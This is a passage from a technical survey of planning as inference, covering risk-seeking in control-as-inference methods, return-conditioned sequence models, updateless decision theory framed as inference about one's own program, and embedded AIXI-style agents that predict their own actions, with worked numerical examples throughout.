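| Proportional to reward | 1/3 ≈ 0.333 | 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.25 | 0.43 |

With the exponential relation, a successful agent probably took the risky action. With the linear relation it probably took the safe one. In general, if the probability of success is c times the utility for some positive constant c, then

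P(success | a) = c × E(U | a),

and comparing actions by their chance of success is the same as comparing them by expected utility. If some utilities are negative, one can first add the same amount to all of them. This changes the probabilities but not the ranking.

Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, used the linear relation for rewards that arrive over time. They objected that Attias had to fix the number of steps in advance, and that the most probable sequence of actions need not have the highest expected reward. In their model, a reward t steps away counts for γ^t times its face value, where γ is a number below 1. They imagine that the process stops at a random time T, which has probability (1 − γ) × γ^T, and that the agent succeeds with a probability equal to the reward at that moment. Averaging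 over the stopping times gives

P(success | policy) = (1 − γ) × expected discounted reward.

The policy most likely to succeed is therefore the one with the highest expected discounted reward, whatever the rewards and however long the process lasts.

They find this policy with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method. The first step computes the probabilities of states and actions under the current policy, given success. The second step uses these probabilities to improve the policy, and the two steps repeat. In the ordinary version of the second step, each action's new probability is its probability given success. In the example, this multiplies the odds of the safe action by 4/3 each time, so an agent that starts at even odds takes the safe action 95% of the time after ten rounds. Toussaint and Storkey preferred a faster update that picks, in each state, the action with the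 highest P(success | a).

The method still involves maximisation. With exact calculations, the faster version is equivalent to policy iteration, an older planning algorithm, so any advantage has to come from better ways of doing the inference. Toussaint and Storkey tested it on a maze of 100 by 100 squares where each move had a 20% chance of going astray. It needed fewer evaluations of the maze's transition probabilities than two standard methods because it ignored squares an agent was unlikely to visit from its starting point. They warned against making too much of this, since one could modify the standard methods to do something similar.

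### Optimism about chance

The exponential relation has an advantage when rewards add up over many steps. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so each step can have its own success variable. The probability of a whole course of events, given success at every step, is then proportional to

P(course of events) × exp(total reward).

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that if the environment is deterministic and all actions have the same prior, the course of events with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. For instance, a route with a total reward of −5 is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as probable as one with a total reward of −7.

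To find the action probabilities, one works backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the logarithm of the probability of success from now on, given state s and action a, and let V(s) be the same quantity before the action is chosen. Leaving out constants, and writing r for the immediate reward and s′ for the next state,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), with the sum taken over the actions.

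Ordinary planning uses r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] in the first line and the largest Q(s, a) in the second. The second difference is usually mild, because the sum is close to its largest term when one action is much better than the others. The first difference is more serious because it makes the agent seek out risks. A single very good outcome can dominate E[exp(V(s′))] even if it is unlikely and the other outcomes are terrible.

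Levine traces the problem to what conditioning does to chance events. The supposition that things went well changes the probabilities of the agent's actions, but it also changes the probabilities of everything the agent doesn't control. In the example, the risky action pays off 25% of the time. Given success under the exponential relation, it paid off with probability

(1/4 × exp(3)) / (1/4 × exp(3) + 3/4) ≈ 0.87.

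The agent in effect plans as if it could influence its luck.

His remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities at their true values and let only the policy change. The probability of each action is then proportional to the exponential of its *expected* reward, so the risky action gets exp(0.75) / (exp(1) + exp(0.75)) ≈ 0.44 and the safe one 0.56. This is an instance of variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is hard to use with the closest one from a more convenient family. Here the family contains every forecast that keeps the true dynamics, and the closest member is the one with the highest value of

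expected total reward + entropy of the agent's choices.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is zero when one option is certain. The entropy term is why the agent still takes the risky action 44% of the time. Dividing the rewards by a small number, called the temperature, makes the agent more decisive, and at a temperature of 0.1 it takes the risky action about 8% of the time. Without Levine's remedy, a low temperature instead makes the agent gamble almost every time, because the rare payoff of 3 then outweighs all the other outcomes.

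Rewarding entropy can be useful while an agent is still learning, because it keeps the agent trying different actions. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, planning as inference is the basis of two widely used learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), and of some methods that language models use to generate answers. The main advantage the survey cites is that an agent can learn from data that another policy collected.

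### Which kind of inference planning is

Researchers have used the phrase "planning as inference" for several different calculations. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, compare them by writing each as a variational problem. Four kinds of inference matter here:

- Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference looks for the single best course of events, choosing the actions and the outcomes of chance together.
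- Marginal MAP inference looks for the best fixed sequence of actions and averages over the outcomes of chance.
- Planning looks for the best policy and averages over the outcomes, so that later actions can depend on what has happened.
- Marginal inference adds up the contributions of all actions as well as all outcomes.

The four problems differ only in how they weight the entropy of various parts of the forecast. Planning has its own set of weights, different from the other three. For planning, the score of a forecast q comes to

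E_q(total reward) − D(q) / λ,

where D(q) measures how far q departs from the true probabilities of the environment and λ is a positive number that sets the agent's attitude to risk. D(q) is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero when two distributions agree and grow as they move apart. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the highest score equals the best value that any policy can achieve of

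(1/λ) × log E[exp(λ × total reward)].

At λ = 1, the best forecast for the risky action in the example gives the payoff a probability of 0.87. The expected reward under this forecast is 2.61 and the penalty for optimism is 0.86, so the risky action scores 1.75, against 1 for the safe one. As λ shrinks, the penalty for a given amount of optimism grows. The safe action scores higher once λ is below about 0.26. As λ approaches zero, the forecast probability approaches the true value of 0.25, and the risky action's score approaches its true expected reward of 0.75. In this limit the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely.

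The theorem bears on Levine's remedy, which is to hold the dynamics fixed. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues object that this generally rules out the best solution to the original problem. They are right at λ = 1, but the solution it rules out is risk-seeking. To maximize expected reward, an agent needs exactly the restriction Levine imposes, and their own method also imposes it as λ approaches zero.

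For any λ, the values that the four kinds of inference compute come in a fixed order:

MAP ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal.

The first three are equal if the environment is deterministic, which explains why MAP inference often works well enough in practice. In a random environment, marginal MAP gives the closest estimate of the usual methods that underestimate the planning value, but it is harder to compute than the planning value itself. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the number of steps needed to compute the planning value grows moderately with the size of the problem, but no known method computes marginal MAP that efficiently.

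Marginal MAP falls short because it ignores the agent's ability to react. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a test in which an agent must be at a goal on the last of seven time steps. The move that leads there depends on the agent's position, which is partly random. The agent can also turn down a dial until any move will take it to the goal, but this reduces its reward from 1 to 0.33. A planner that compares fixed sequences has to fix the last move before the agent's position is known, so it turns down the dial and gets 0.33. It does this even though it replans at every step and could have chosen the right move when the time came. An agent using perfect MAP inference averages about 0.13. The planning method leaves the dial alone, waits, and gets 1.

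Exact planning becomes impractical when a state has many parts, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parts. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues developed value belief propagation, an approximate method that passes messages between the parts of the model but isn't guaranteed to converge. They tested it on 5,000 artificial problems small enough to solve exactly, with two actions and four time steps. In very random environments, it estimated values and chose actions better than exact versions of the other kinds of inference. In nearly deterministic environments, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because the approximation error mattered more than the type of inference.

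The evaluation also used sixty problems from a 2011 planning competition, ten from each of six domains. In the four domains that were almost deterministic, the new method was competitive with the best existing ones. In the other two, which had about a fifth of the maximum possible randomness, it clearly outperformed a marginal MAP planner whose predecessor had come second in the 2018 competition. None of the six domains was as random as the artificial problems on which the method had its largest advantage.

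### Planning by expected free energy

Planning as inference has also served as a theory of how people and animals plan. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, draws a parallel with perception: the inference that works out the state of the world from sensory data can also work out which action to take. Active inference, a theory that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, goes further and treats perception, learning and action as a single process of inference. An agent that follows it also values information. It prefers a plan u, here a sequence of actions, with a low expected free energy:

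G(u) = risk + ambiguity − novelty.

Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of states the agent expects and the distribution it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the agent's observations given the state, so it is high when observations would provide little information about the state. Novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about the unknown parameters of its own model.

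Earlier methods searched through possible plans and calculated G(u) for each. de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, wanted the choice of a plan to come out of the inference itself, partly because an agent can interrupt such a process at any time and still have a usable answer. They add two kinds of terms to the agent's model. One describes the preferred states, and the others, which they call epistemic priors, favour informative plans. They prove that ordinary variational inference in the enlarged model then minimises

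expected G(u) + complexity,

where complexity is the cost of moving away from the agent's initial beliefs. The epistemic priors depend on the very forecast that the inference is supposed to produce, and this circularity makes the problem harder to solve.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, replace these priors with explicit entropy terms. They also show that the 2025 construction is still a form of marginal inference, which lets a forecast look good by counting on favourable events that no policy could bring about. Proper planning also requires the correction that Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues found, a penalty on the entropy of the agent's choices. In three simulated grid worlds, the version with both the planning correction and the information-seeking terms outperformed versions that lacked either. In some of these worlds, looking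 around was useful only for learning the model's parameters. The new method found these exploratory actions, but an earlier method that alternated between updating the forecast and updating the priors did not.

Nuijten and colleagues describe planning with the correction alone as maximising expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' theorem implies that this is true only if the forecast must also keep the true dynamics, or in the limit as λ approaches zero. At λ = 1, the corrected score is still 1.75 for the risky action and 1 for the safe one.

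Expected free energy also differs from expected utility when the forecast is accurate. Suppose the agent's preference for each outcome is proportional to exp(reward), and neither action is ambiguous or teaches it anything. With the three possible rewards 0, 1 and 3, the preferences add up to exp(0) + exp(1) + exp(3) ≈ 23.8, whose logarithm is 3.17. The risk of each action is this figure minus its expected reward and minus the entropy of its outcomes:

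safe action: 3.17 − 1 − 0 = 2.17

risky action: 3.17 − 0.75 − 0.56 = 1.86.

The agent prefers the risky action, although it knows the action pays off only 25% of the time, because its preferences are spread over several outcomes and a gamble matches them better than a certainty does. De Vries and colleagues regard this bias towards a wide range of future states as a way of keeping options open. That may be useful in an uncertain environment, but anyone who wants to maximise expected utility would have to remove the bias.

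### Models conditioned on a high return

Some systems, such as the Decision Transformer of 2021, apply planning as inference without an explicit model of the environment. Engineers train a sequence model, the same type of program as a language model, on records of past behaviour, each including the total reward, or return. To get good behaviour, they enter a high return as if it had been observed, and the model predicts the actions.

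These models are also optimistic about chance. Suppose the records contain 40 safe actions that each paid 1, and 40 risky actions, of which 10 paid 3 and the rest paid nothing. If the user asks for a return of 3, only the 10 successful risky actions match, so a model that has learned the records perfectly takes the risky action every time and earns an average of 0.75. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model takes the safe action every time and earns 1, so asking for the higher return lowers the average. This can't happen in a deterministic environment, because an action that once led to a high return in some state will do so again. One fix is to label each record with the average return for that action in that state, instead of the return it actually got, so that asking for the highest label selects the safe action. But this requires estimating the averages, which is much of the work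 the method was meant to avoid.

A separate fault, predictor–policy incoherence, appears when the model makes several choices in a row. It is a mismatch between the behaviour the model predicts and the policy that results from using its predictions. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) develops this recent idea for models that generate one action at a time, conditioning each on the goal and the current state.

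Suppose going left leads to a room where every move reaches the goal half the time, and going right leads to a room where one of four moves always reaches the goal and the other three never do. In records of random behaviour, going left succeeded 1/2 of the time and going right 1/4, so a model conditioned on success goes left with probability 2/3. But the model will condition on success again before its second move, so if it went right, it would then pick the winning move and reach the goal every time. It goes left too often because it predicts its own later moves from records of random moves.

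Retraining the model on its own attempts corrects this prediction. In its new records, going right always succeeds and going left succeeds half the time, so the odds of going right double with each round. The probability of going right rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Each round makes the same update as the ordinary second step of expectation-maximization. Retraining doesn't remove the optimism about chance, because a return of 3 still appears only in records of the risky action, however often the model is retrained.

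## Updateless choice as inference about one's own output

Planning as inference usually works out what follows from an action in a model of the agent's surroundings. An agent can make the same kind of calculation about its own program. Let A be that program and p a policy, and suppose that the agent contains a reasoner that can estimate

E(U | A implements p),

the expected utility given that A implements p, for any policy p. An updateless agent with such a reasoner needs no separate planner. It obtains the estimate for each policy and follows the policy with the highest one. Each estimate already allows for what the agent's actions will lead to, how others will respond, and what the agent will do later. The resulting rule is UDT 1.1, with Dai's "mathematical intuition" supplying conditional expectations.

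### From estimates to an action

The agent gets to an action in four steps:

1. Self-description: the agent's model of the world includes a description of A, so that "A implements p" means something in the model.
2. Conditional query: for each policy p, the reasoner supposes that A implements p and estimates the utility.
3. Comparison: the agent picks the policy p* with the highest estimate.
4. Output: on receiving the observation x, A returns p*(x).

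Only step 2 is inference. For step 1, a programmer can supply the source code, or A can reproduce it by quining. Step 2 includes finding the places in the world where that code matters, such as a predictor's model of the agent. Step 3 is a maximisation, and the algorithm in *Towards a New Decision Theory* also ends with one. Dai describes it as a brute-force search to keep things simple, and expects a real agent to do something cleverer. Step 4 only executes the choice, which makes the supposition behind one estimate true and those behind all the others false.

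Estimating utilities is a problem of logical uncertainty, but the reframing leaves open the decision-theoretic problem of choosing what to condition on. An EDT agent, for example, could use the same reasoner to estimate E(U | a, x). *Coherent Care* reports the philosopher Daniel Herrmann's view that UDT simply applies EDT's criterion to policies. This describes the calculation accurately, whether or not it reconciles the two theories.

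### Counterfactual mugging with a success variable

The agent doesn't need the comparison in step 3 if it also conditions on success and then infers which policy it probably implements. In counterfactual mugging, the payoff U ranges from −$100 to $10,000, so one can set the probability of success to (U + 100) / 10,100.

| Policy | Success if heads | Success if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
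| Refuse if asked | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

If the agent starts with equal odds on paying and refusing, conditioning on success alone gives

P(pay | success) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.98.

Conditioning on tails as well gives

P(pay | success, tails) = 0 / (0 + 0.0099) = 0.

Both calculations use the same model, prior and method of inference. The agent favours paying in the first because it doesn't condition on the result of the coin toss. Treating choice as inference therefore doesn't make an agent updateless. Planning methods normally condition on the agent's current state, and an agent that did so here would refuse to pay.

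The exact probabilities depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If one adds c dollars to every outcome instead of 100, before dividing by the new maximum, the probability of paying given success is

(4,950 + c) / (4,950 + 2c).

This is 0.98 at c = 100 but only 0.60 at c = 10,000. Similarly, conditioning on tails makes refusing certain only at c = 100, where paying on tails can never count as success. At c = 10,000, the probability of refusing is just over one half. The ranking of the policies doesn't change, so the agent can still reliably follow the better policy by picking the more probable one, but that reintroduces the maximisation.

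A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* suggests another way to turn choice into prediction. The agent predicts what its creator would have listed for its actual input, given enough time and computing power to write out a table of the best output for every possible input. It then returns that output. It pays Omega, since the creator would have expected to gain from this when writing the program. The agent doesn't compare outputs itself, but it has to predict the result of the creator's comparison, so the maximisation is still there, done by the imagined creator. The proposal also ties the agent to its creator's view of each problem, so if two people who would defect in a prisoner's dilemma each build such an agent, the agents defect too.

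Dai's own treatment of the mugging keeps the comparison. He writes the problem as a short program that runs once for each side of the coin. The agent begins with $100. In one run, the program calls the agent and deducts $100 if it pays. In the other, it calls Omega's prediction routine and adds $10,000 if the routine forecasts payment. The agent can read the cost of paying straight from the program. For the benefit, it has to look inside the prediction routine and estimate how much a decision to pay would raise the probability of a favourable forecast. If that increase is m, paying is better when

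1/2 × $10,000 × m > 1/2 × $100,

which means when m is above one percentage point. Everything else in the problem is simple arithmetic, so the inference comes down to estimating m.

### Why the reframing might help in building agents

No single work makes the full case that this matters for building agents, so it has to be assembled from narrower claims. According to LessWrong, handling dynamic inconsistency correctly is critical for safe artificial general intelligence, since such a system would have to analyse its own behaviour and that of any successor it might build. If it were dynamically inconsistent, it would have an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. This is a reason to want an updateless agent, whether or not it chooses by inference.

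Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give a more practical reason for an agent to model itself. A machine that must check its own integrity and maintain, repair or upgrade itself needs an accurate model of how it works. They then saw this need mostly in distant space probes and in robots working where people would die.

The forum post *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* makes the most direct case for treating planning and inference as one process. People interpret what they see by reasoning backwards from observations to causes, and they plan by reasoning backwards from a goal to what would bring it about, until they reach their own actions. The author expects results about one process to suggest results about the other. For example, the information bottleneck method compresses a variable while keeping as much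 as possible of what it reveals about another. A plan may be a similar compression of the world the agent wants, since the agent can bring that world about only through its actions. The author is unsure whether this is a real insight or a "fake framework" and offers it mainly as a guide for research.

The post also claims that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the cross-entropy between a target distribution and the real one. This is correct if the target probability of each outcome is proportional to exp(utility). The cross-entropy of an action is then a constant minus its expected utility. For the choice between a certain reward of 1 and a one-in-four chance of 3, the values are

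safe action: 3.17 − 1 = 2.17

risky action: 3.17 − 0.75 = 2.42,

so the safe action wins, as it does under expected utility. The "risk" term in active inference also subtracts the entropy of the outcomes, which is why it favours the gamble. Whether planning by inference matches expected utility can thus depend on a single term.

One attraction for an agent's designer is that a single component does all the reasoning, so a better understanding of physics or of other people would improve the agent's choices without any change to the rest of its program. The drawback is that mistakes also affect its choices directly, since the agent has no separate planner that might catch a wrong estimate.

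Another attraction is that the agent needs no fixed boundary between itself and the world. Demski and Garrabrant contrast embedded agents with Alexei, a video game player. Alexei's game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels, and he can hold all of it in his head. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows how any given game would respond to his inputs, so he can plan by imagining different button presses. Everitt and colleagues think a similar separation is accurate for programs that play chess or Go.

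An embedded agent can't treat the world as a function of its button presses. In the 2009 discussion of UDT, Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent can't simulate the rest of the universe exactly while leaving itself out, because the transistors in its computer pull gravitationally on their surroundings and their states depend on calculations the agent hasn't finished. The query "what if A implements p?" doesn't require the agent to separate itself from everything else, because A is a mathematical object and the reasoner has to work out where in the world it runs.

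Some boundary remains, because someone still has to specify which program A is. Step 4 also assumes that the agent's body does what A returns. Everitt and colleagues warn that when the environment contains the agent, it might alter the agent's algorithm, so that the agent's actions differ from its plans.

The reframing may also handle copies without a special rule. If two machines run A, supposing that A implements p determines what both do. Everitt and colleagues describe such an agent as meeting "echoes" of its own decision making. They argue that weaker links of the same kind are common, as when employers judge whether an employee is trustworthy or parents guess what their children intend.

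A reasoner could treat all these links as ordinary dependence on A's output, but it would have to find them and judge their strength. The reasoner itself would therefore still face the problem of logical counterfactuals.

### What choosing differently would imply

Supposing that the agent chose a certain action can also imply something about that action's value. In a puzzle by the computer scientist Gary Drescher, an agent has several numbered actions, each worth its number. The agent knows that it maximises utility and that action 7 is worth 7. If it supposes that it chooses action 6, it seems to follow that action 6 is worth at least 7.

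Dai accepted part of this reasoning. He said that when a UDT agent predicts the consequences of choosing action 6, it should assume that action 6 has the higher expected utility. If a very similar agent is about to face the same decision, the UDT agent should then predict that the other agent will also choose action 6. But Dai's agent makes this assumption only while predicting. It then drops the assumption and uses a separate routine to assign a utility to the predicted events. The predicted event is a payment of 6, so action 6 gets a value of 6.

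Yudkowsky thought the agent needed a principled way to block the bad inference. If someone forgot what they had chosen and a reliable witness told them it was action 6, they would rightly conclude that they had judged it best. They must not draw that conclusion while still choosing. Yudkowsky compared this with the Kennedy assassination. On learning that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, one would conclude that someone else did. But on the usual view of the causes, if Oswald *had not* shot him, nobody would have. Yudkowsky wanted the agent to reason in the second way and thought causal graphs would let it.

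Another participant thought it would be enough to keep the imagined agent's beliefs separate from the real agent's, so that the imagined agent could believe action 6 is best without the real one agreeing. Yudkowsky replied that this still needs exact rules about which conclusions the real agent may adopt.

Dai's answer works in Drescher's puzzle because the rules fix each payoff. It is less reliable when the agent is unsure of a payoff and its own judgement is evidence about that payoff. Suppose one action, Certain, always yields 7. Another, Uncertain, yields 10 if the result of a long calculation is even and 2 if it is odd, and the two results are equally likely. Choosing Uncertain without doing the calculation yields 6 on average. But if the agent believes it would choose Uncertain only after finding that the result was even, its expected payoff conditional on choosing Uncertain is 10.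 If it then chooses Uncertain because of this estimate, without doing the calculation, it gets 6 on average instead of a guaranteed 7.

An accurate self-model corrects the mistake. If the agent knows that it chooses Uncertain whenever its estimate for Uncertain is above 7, then choosing Uncertain gives it no evidence about the calculation. The estimate falls to 6, and the agent chooses Certain. But the agent may be able to deduce that it will choose Certain, in which case its estimate for Uncertain depends on a supposition that it knows is false.

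### Actions as both choices and evidence

Everitt and colleagues built a model of agents whose actions are both choices and evidence. Looking at cat pictures online, in their example, may be a way of putting off work and also a sign that the air in the room is bad. For a single decision, their model has a hidden state s, an action a and an observation e that follows the action:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

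The hidden state s contains facts about the agent that the agent can't access, and P(a | s) is the agent's model of how those facts influence its behaviour. An EDT agent weights the hidden states by P(s | a), and a CDT agent weights them by P(s). The two theories differ when an action is evidence about a state that it does not cause.

Like EDT, the reframing treats the supposition that A implements p as evidence. This can usefully change the reasoner's beliefs about copies of A, but it can also change beliefs about why A's designers wrote the program as they did, or about a defect that affected both the program and the agent's prospects. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a variant of the tobacco case, in which an EDT agent declines to pet a kitten because petting it would be evidence of a parasite that makes people fond of cats. To avoid such mistakes, the reasoner must know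 enough about A that A's choice is no further evidence of the defect, or it must interpret the supposition causally.

When an agent acts repeatedly, Everitt and colleagues find that EDT has two natural extensions and CDT only one. An EDT agent can treat its next action as evidence, or its whole policy. Suppose that an agent will see inside Newcomb's opaque box at its first step and choose at its second, and that it thinks it equally likely to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer whatever it sees. If it conditions only on its first action, its probability of seeing the million is

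0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

If it conditions on a policy of always taking one box, the probability is 0.99. The reframing follows the second approach, because otherwise the agent would forecast its later choices from general beliefs about itself while still deciding what they should be. However, Everitt and colleagues' agents are not updateless, because their value functions estimate only the reward that comes after a given history. An agent that has seen tails therefore treats that result as fixed.

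### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose an agent does whatever its reasoner predicts it will do. Whether the reasoner predicts that the agent will pay Omega or refuse, the prediction will be accurate. Training the reasoner for accuracy therefore wouldn't favor predicting payment, even though paying is worth $4,950. Predicting one's own output becomes planning only when utility affects the prediction, through either comparing policies or conditioning on success.

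Conditioning on success does not completely remove the problem. In ordinary planning as inference, a designer can give every action the same prior probability for convenience. Here the prior over policies is also the agent's belief about itself. If the agent thinks there is only a 1% chance that it is the kind of agent that pays, then in the mugging

P(pay | success) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.34.

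An agent that picks the more probable policy refuses, which confirms its belief that it was unlikely to pay. If it instead adopts 0.34 as its new belief and conditions on success again, the probability of paying rises to 0.96, and after a third round to more than 0.99. Each round multiplies the odds of paying by about 50. But an agent that was certain it would refuse would never change its mind, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero.

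Comparing conditional expectations avoids this direct dependence on the prior, since a policy with a 1% probability can have the highest expected utility. But the estimate for that policy may be wrong, and the agent may never find out. A logical inductor can undervalue the $10 bill indefinitely in this way. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* treats this problem as separate from logical updatelessness.

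Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, since otherwise the agent could not condition on taking it. But they also assume that the agent's actual policy is deterministic, so the model assigns positive probability to actions that the policy rules out. They accept this mismatch because they are studying errors of planning, and they assume that the model is accurate in every respect that matters to the agent. A designer would have to ensure that the model is accurate about actions the agent almost never takes.

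In the mugging, a tiny probability of paying can have the wrong explanation. Suppose the agent expects to refuse. It gives itself one chance in a million of paying by design, and one in ten thousand of paying because of a malfunction that Omega can't foresee. Given that it pays, the probability that it does so by design is only 1/101. The conditional value of paying is then

1/2 × (−$100) + 1/2 × 1/101 × $10,000 ≈ −$0.50.

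The agent refuses to pay, although a policy of paying by design is still worth $4,950. The agent's probabilities are consistent with one another, and it correctly predicts that it will refuse.

Conditioning on what A returns, instead of on what the machine does, excludes mechanical faults. But an agent that is nearly certain that A refuses may find that the most likely explanation for A paying is that the agent has misunderstood its own code. Supposing that A pays would then give the agent reason to doubt its other beliefs about A, including the belief that Omega's prediction depends on A, and that dependence is what makes paying worthwhile.

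### The cost of inference

The reasoner does a planner's work in the sense that its estimates determine the best policy, but finding that policy may take far more computation than evaluating any one candidate. Suppose an agent wins a prize for entering the right 128-bit key and can evaluate any one key in a microsecond. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys, and if the lock is well designed, no practical method of finding the right one is much faster than guessing. Conditioning on success gives the right key a probability of 1, but the agent would still have to break the lock to calculate which key that is.

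*Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors* acknowledges that reasoning backwards is often harder than reasoning forwards. An agent that could infer the state of everything in the universe would have to be at least as big as the universe. A commenter on the post pointed out that cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to compute but impractical to reverse without a secret. The commenter also thought the average case more important than the worst, because an agent that can monitor its progress and correct its course can manage with rough approximations. People and animals survive partly by avoiding situations that would require them to do the impossible.

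The post also mentions paradoxes of infinite recursion, which arise when an agent models itself or other agents who are modelling it. Assuming a fixed policy avoids part of this difficulty. To evaluate action 6 in Drescher's puzzle, Dai's agent replaces its own program with the instruction "return action 6" and works out what would happen next, so it doesn't have to run itself to find out what it would choose. But other agents may still be reasoning about *how* it chooses, and the agent can't learn where their reasoning will lead by substituting a fixed answer. The post leaves this problem to a theory of approximation that nobody has yet completed.

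Leaving out observations increases the computation needed. For the urn with five red and five white balls, Dai suggests that an agent could generate random functions from histories to predictions, calculate the average score of each, and keep the best. There are 671 possible histories after which the agent must make a prediction. Even if it may state only ten different probabilities, it has 10^671 functions to choose from. An agent that updates can make each prediction by counting the balls left in the urn.

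Dai's agent can sometimes take a similar shortcut. It can ignore any program that never calls it with the input it has received, provided that the program's behaviour is also independent of its output. Once it has seen a red ball, it can ignore the orders that begin with white, but once it has seen tails in the mugging, it can't ignore heads. An updateless agent has to check for such a dependence before ignoring a possibility, whereas an agent that updates drops the other possibilities without checking. The check takes the same reasoning about its own output that the shortcut was meant to avoid.

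## Formal agents that predict their own actions

Several mathematical models now describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else in their world. Such an agent can still condition on everything it has seen, in which case it is not updateless and refuses to pay Omega after tails. Most of the theorems proved so far are about agents that condition in this way.

### Joint AIXI

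The usual starting point is AIXI, an idealised learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers a very broad class of programs that could be its environment. Each program takes in the agent's actions and returns percepts, which consist of an observation and a reward. A program whose shortest description is K bits long has a prior weight of 2^−K, so simpler programs get more weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' law and plans to maximise its expected total reward. No computer can run it. AIXI is not updateless, and it doesn't model itself, but treats its actions as inputs from outside the world.

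Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the most direct way of removing this separation. Their joint AIXI treats its history as a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, and predicts the whole sequence with one distribution, ξ. This is Solomonoff's universal distribution, a weighted mixture of all the programs that might generate such a sequence. To plan, the agent uses

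ξ(next percept | history, next action).

In Joint AIXI, taking an action changes the weights of the programs, because some of them expected the action more than others. Suppose two programs have equal weight, and one gave the action a probability of 0.9 while the other gave it 0.1. When the agent supposes that it takes the action, the first program's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Joint AIXI therefore follows a form of EDT. It models itself, but it is not updateless. It also ignores what its intended later actions would reveal, and considers only what its actions so far reveal.

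Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that such an agent would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail in an environment where each percept simply copies the agent's last action, so that action 1 earns a reward of 1 and action 0 earns nothing. For some sequences of actions, the probability ξ gives the correct percept keeps falling below some fixed number less than 1. The probability of the whole series of correct percepts, which is the product of these probabilities, therefore shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture avoids this because it includes the copying rule as an environment, with a prior weight that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. In joint AIXI, a program that has the copying rule right can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

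A small correction called normalisation removes this failure. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1. Suppose ξ gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.001, leaving 0.399 for the possibility that the sequence ends. Dividing both by their total of 0.601 raises the correct bit's probability to about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with normalisation, the agent's predictions in any deterministic environment converge on the correct percepts, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that the result extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

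Also, no ordinary program could produce the harmful sequences of actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume an adversary chooses the actions, because joint AIXI's own choices are too hard to compute to be among its hypotheses. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself, or whether it learns to act well in reasonable environments.

### Beliefs about whole universes

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, begin from the same joint prediction but look for hypotheses that include the agent's actual behaviour. They call each hypothesis a universe. A universe gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for its percepts, and may contain other agents that are learning about this one. An embedded Bayesian agent has a prior over universes and updates it twice in each round, once on its own action and once on the percept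 that follows. Its overall forecast ρ then has two parts:

self-model: ρ(next action | history)

environment model: ρ(next percept | history, next action).

The agent chooses by replacing the self-model with a policy π, keeping the environment model, and looking for the π with the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues call the result an embedded best response. It requires every action to have nonzero probability under ρ, because the environment model is undefined for actions with zero probability. Including one universe where the agent acts at random is enough to ensure this.

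Take the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which pays 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one player defects. Suppose an agent gives 40% to a universe where both players cooperate, 40% to one where both defect, and 20% to one where each chooses independently at random. Conditional on its own cooperation, the other player cooperates with probability

(0.4 + 0.2 × 1/4) / (0.4 + 0.2 × 1/2) = 0.9.

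The agent assigns probability 0.9 to the other player cooperating if it cooperates itself, and 0.1 if it defects. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so the agent cooperates. If it updated its beliefs about universes only on percepts, as a CDT agent would, it would assign probability 0.5 to the other player cooperating either way. Cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2, so the agent would defect.

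Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because current sequence models also estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. They set aside FDT and the version of EDT that conditions on whole policies, which they consider hard to formalise in this setting. Their agent therefore models itself but is not updateless.

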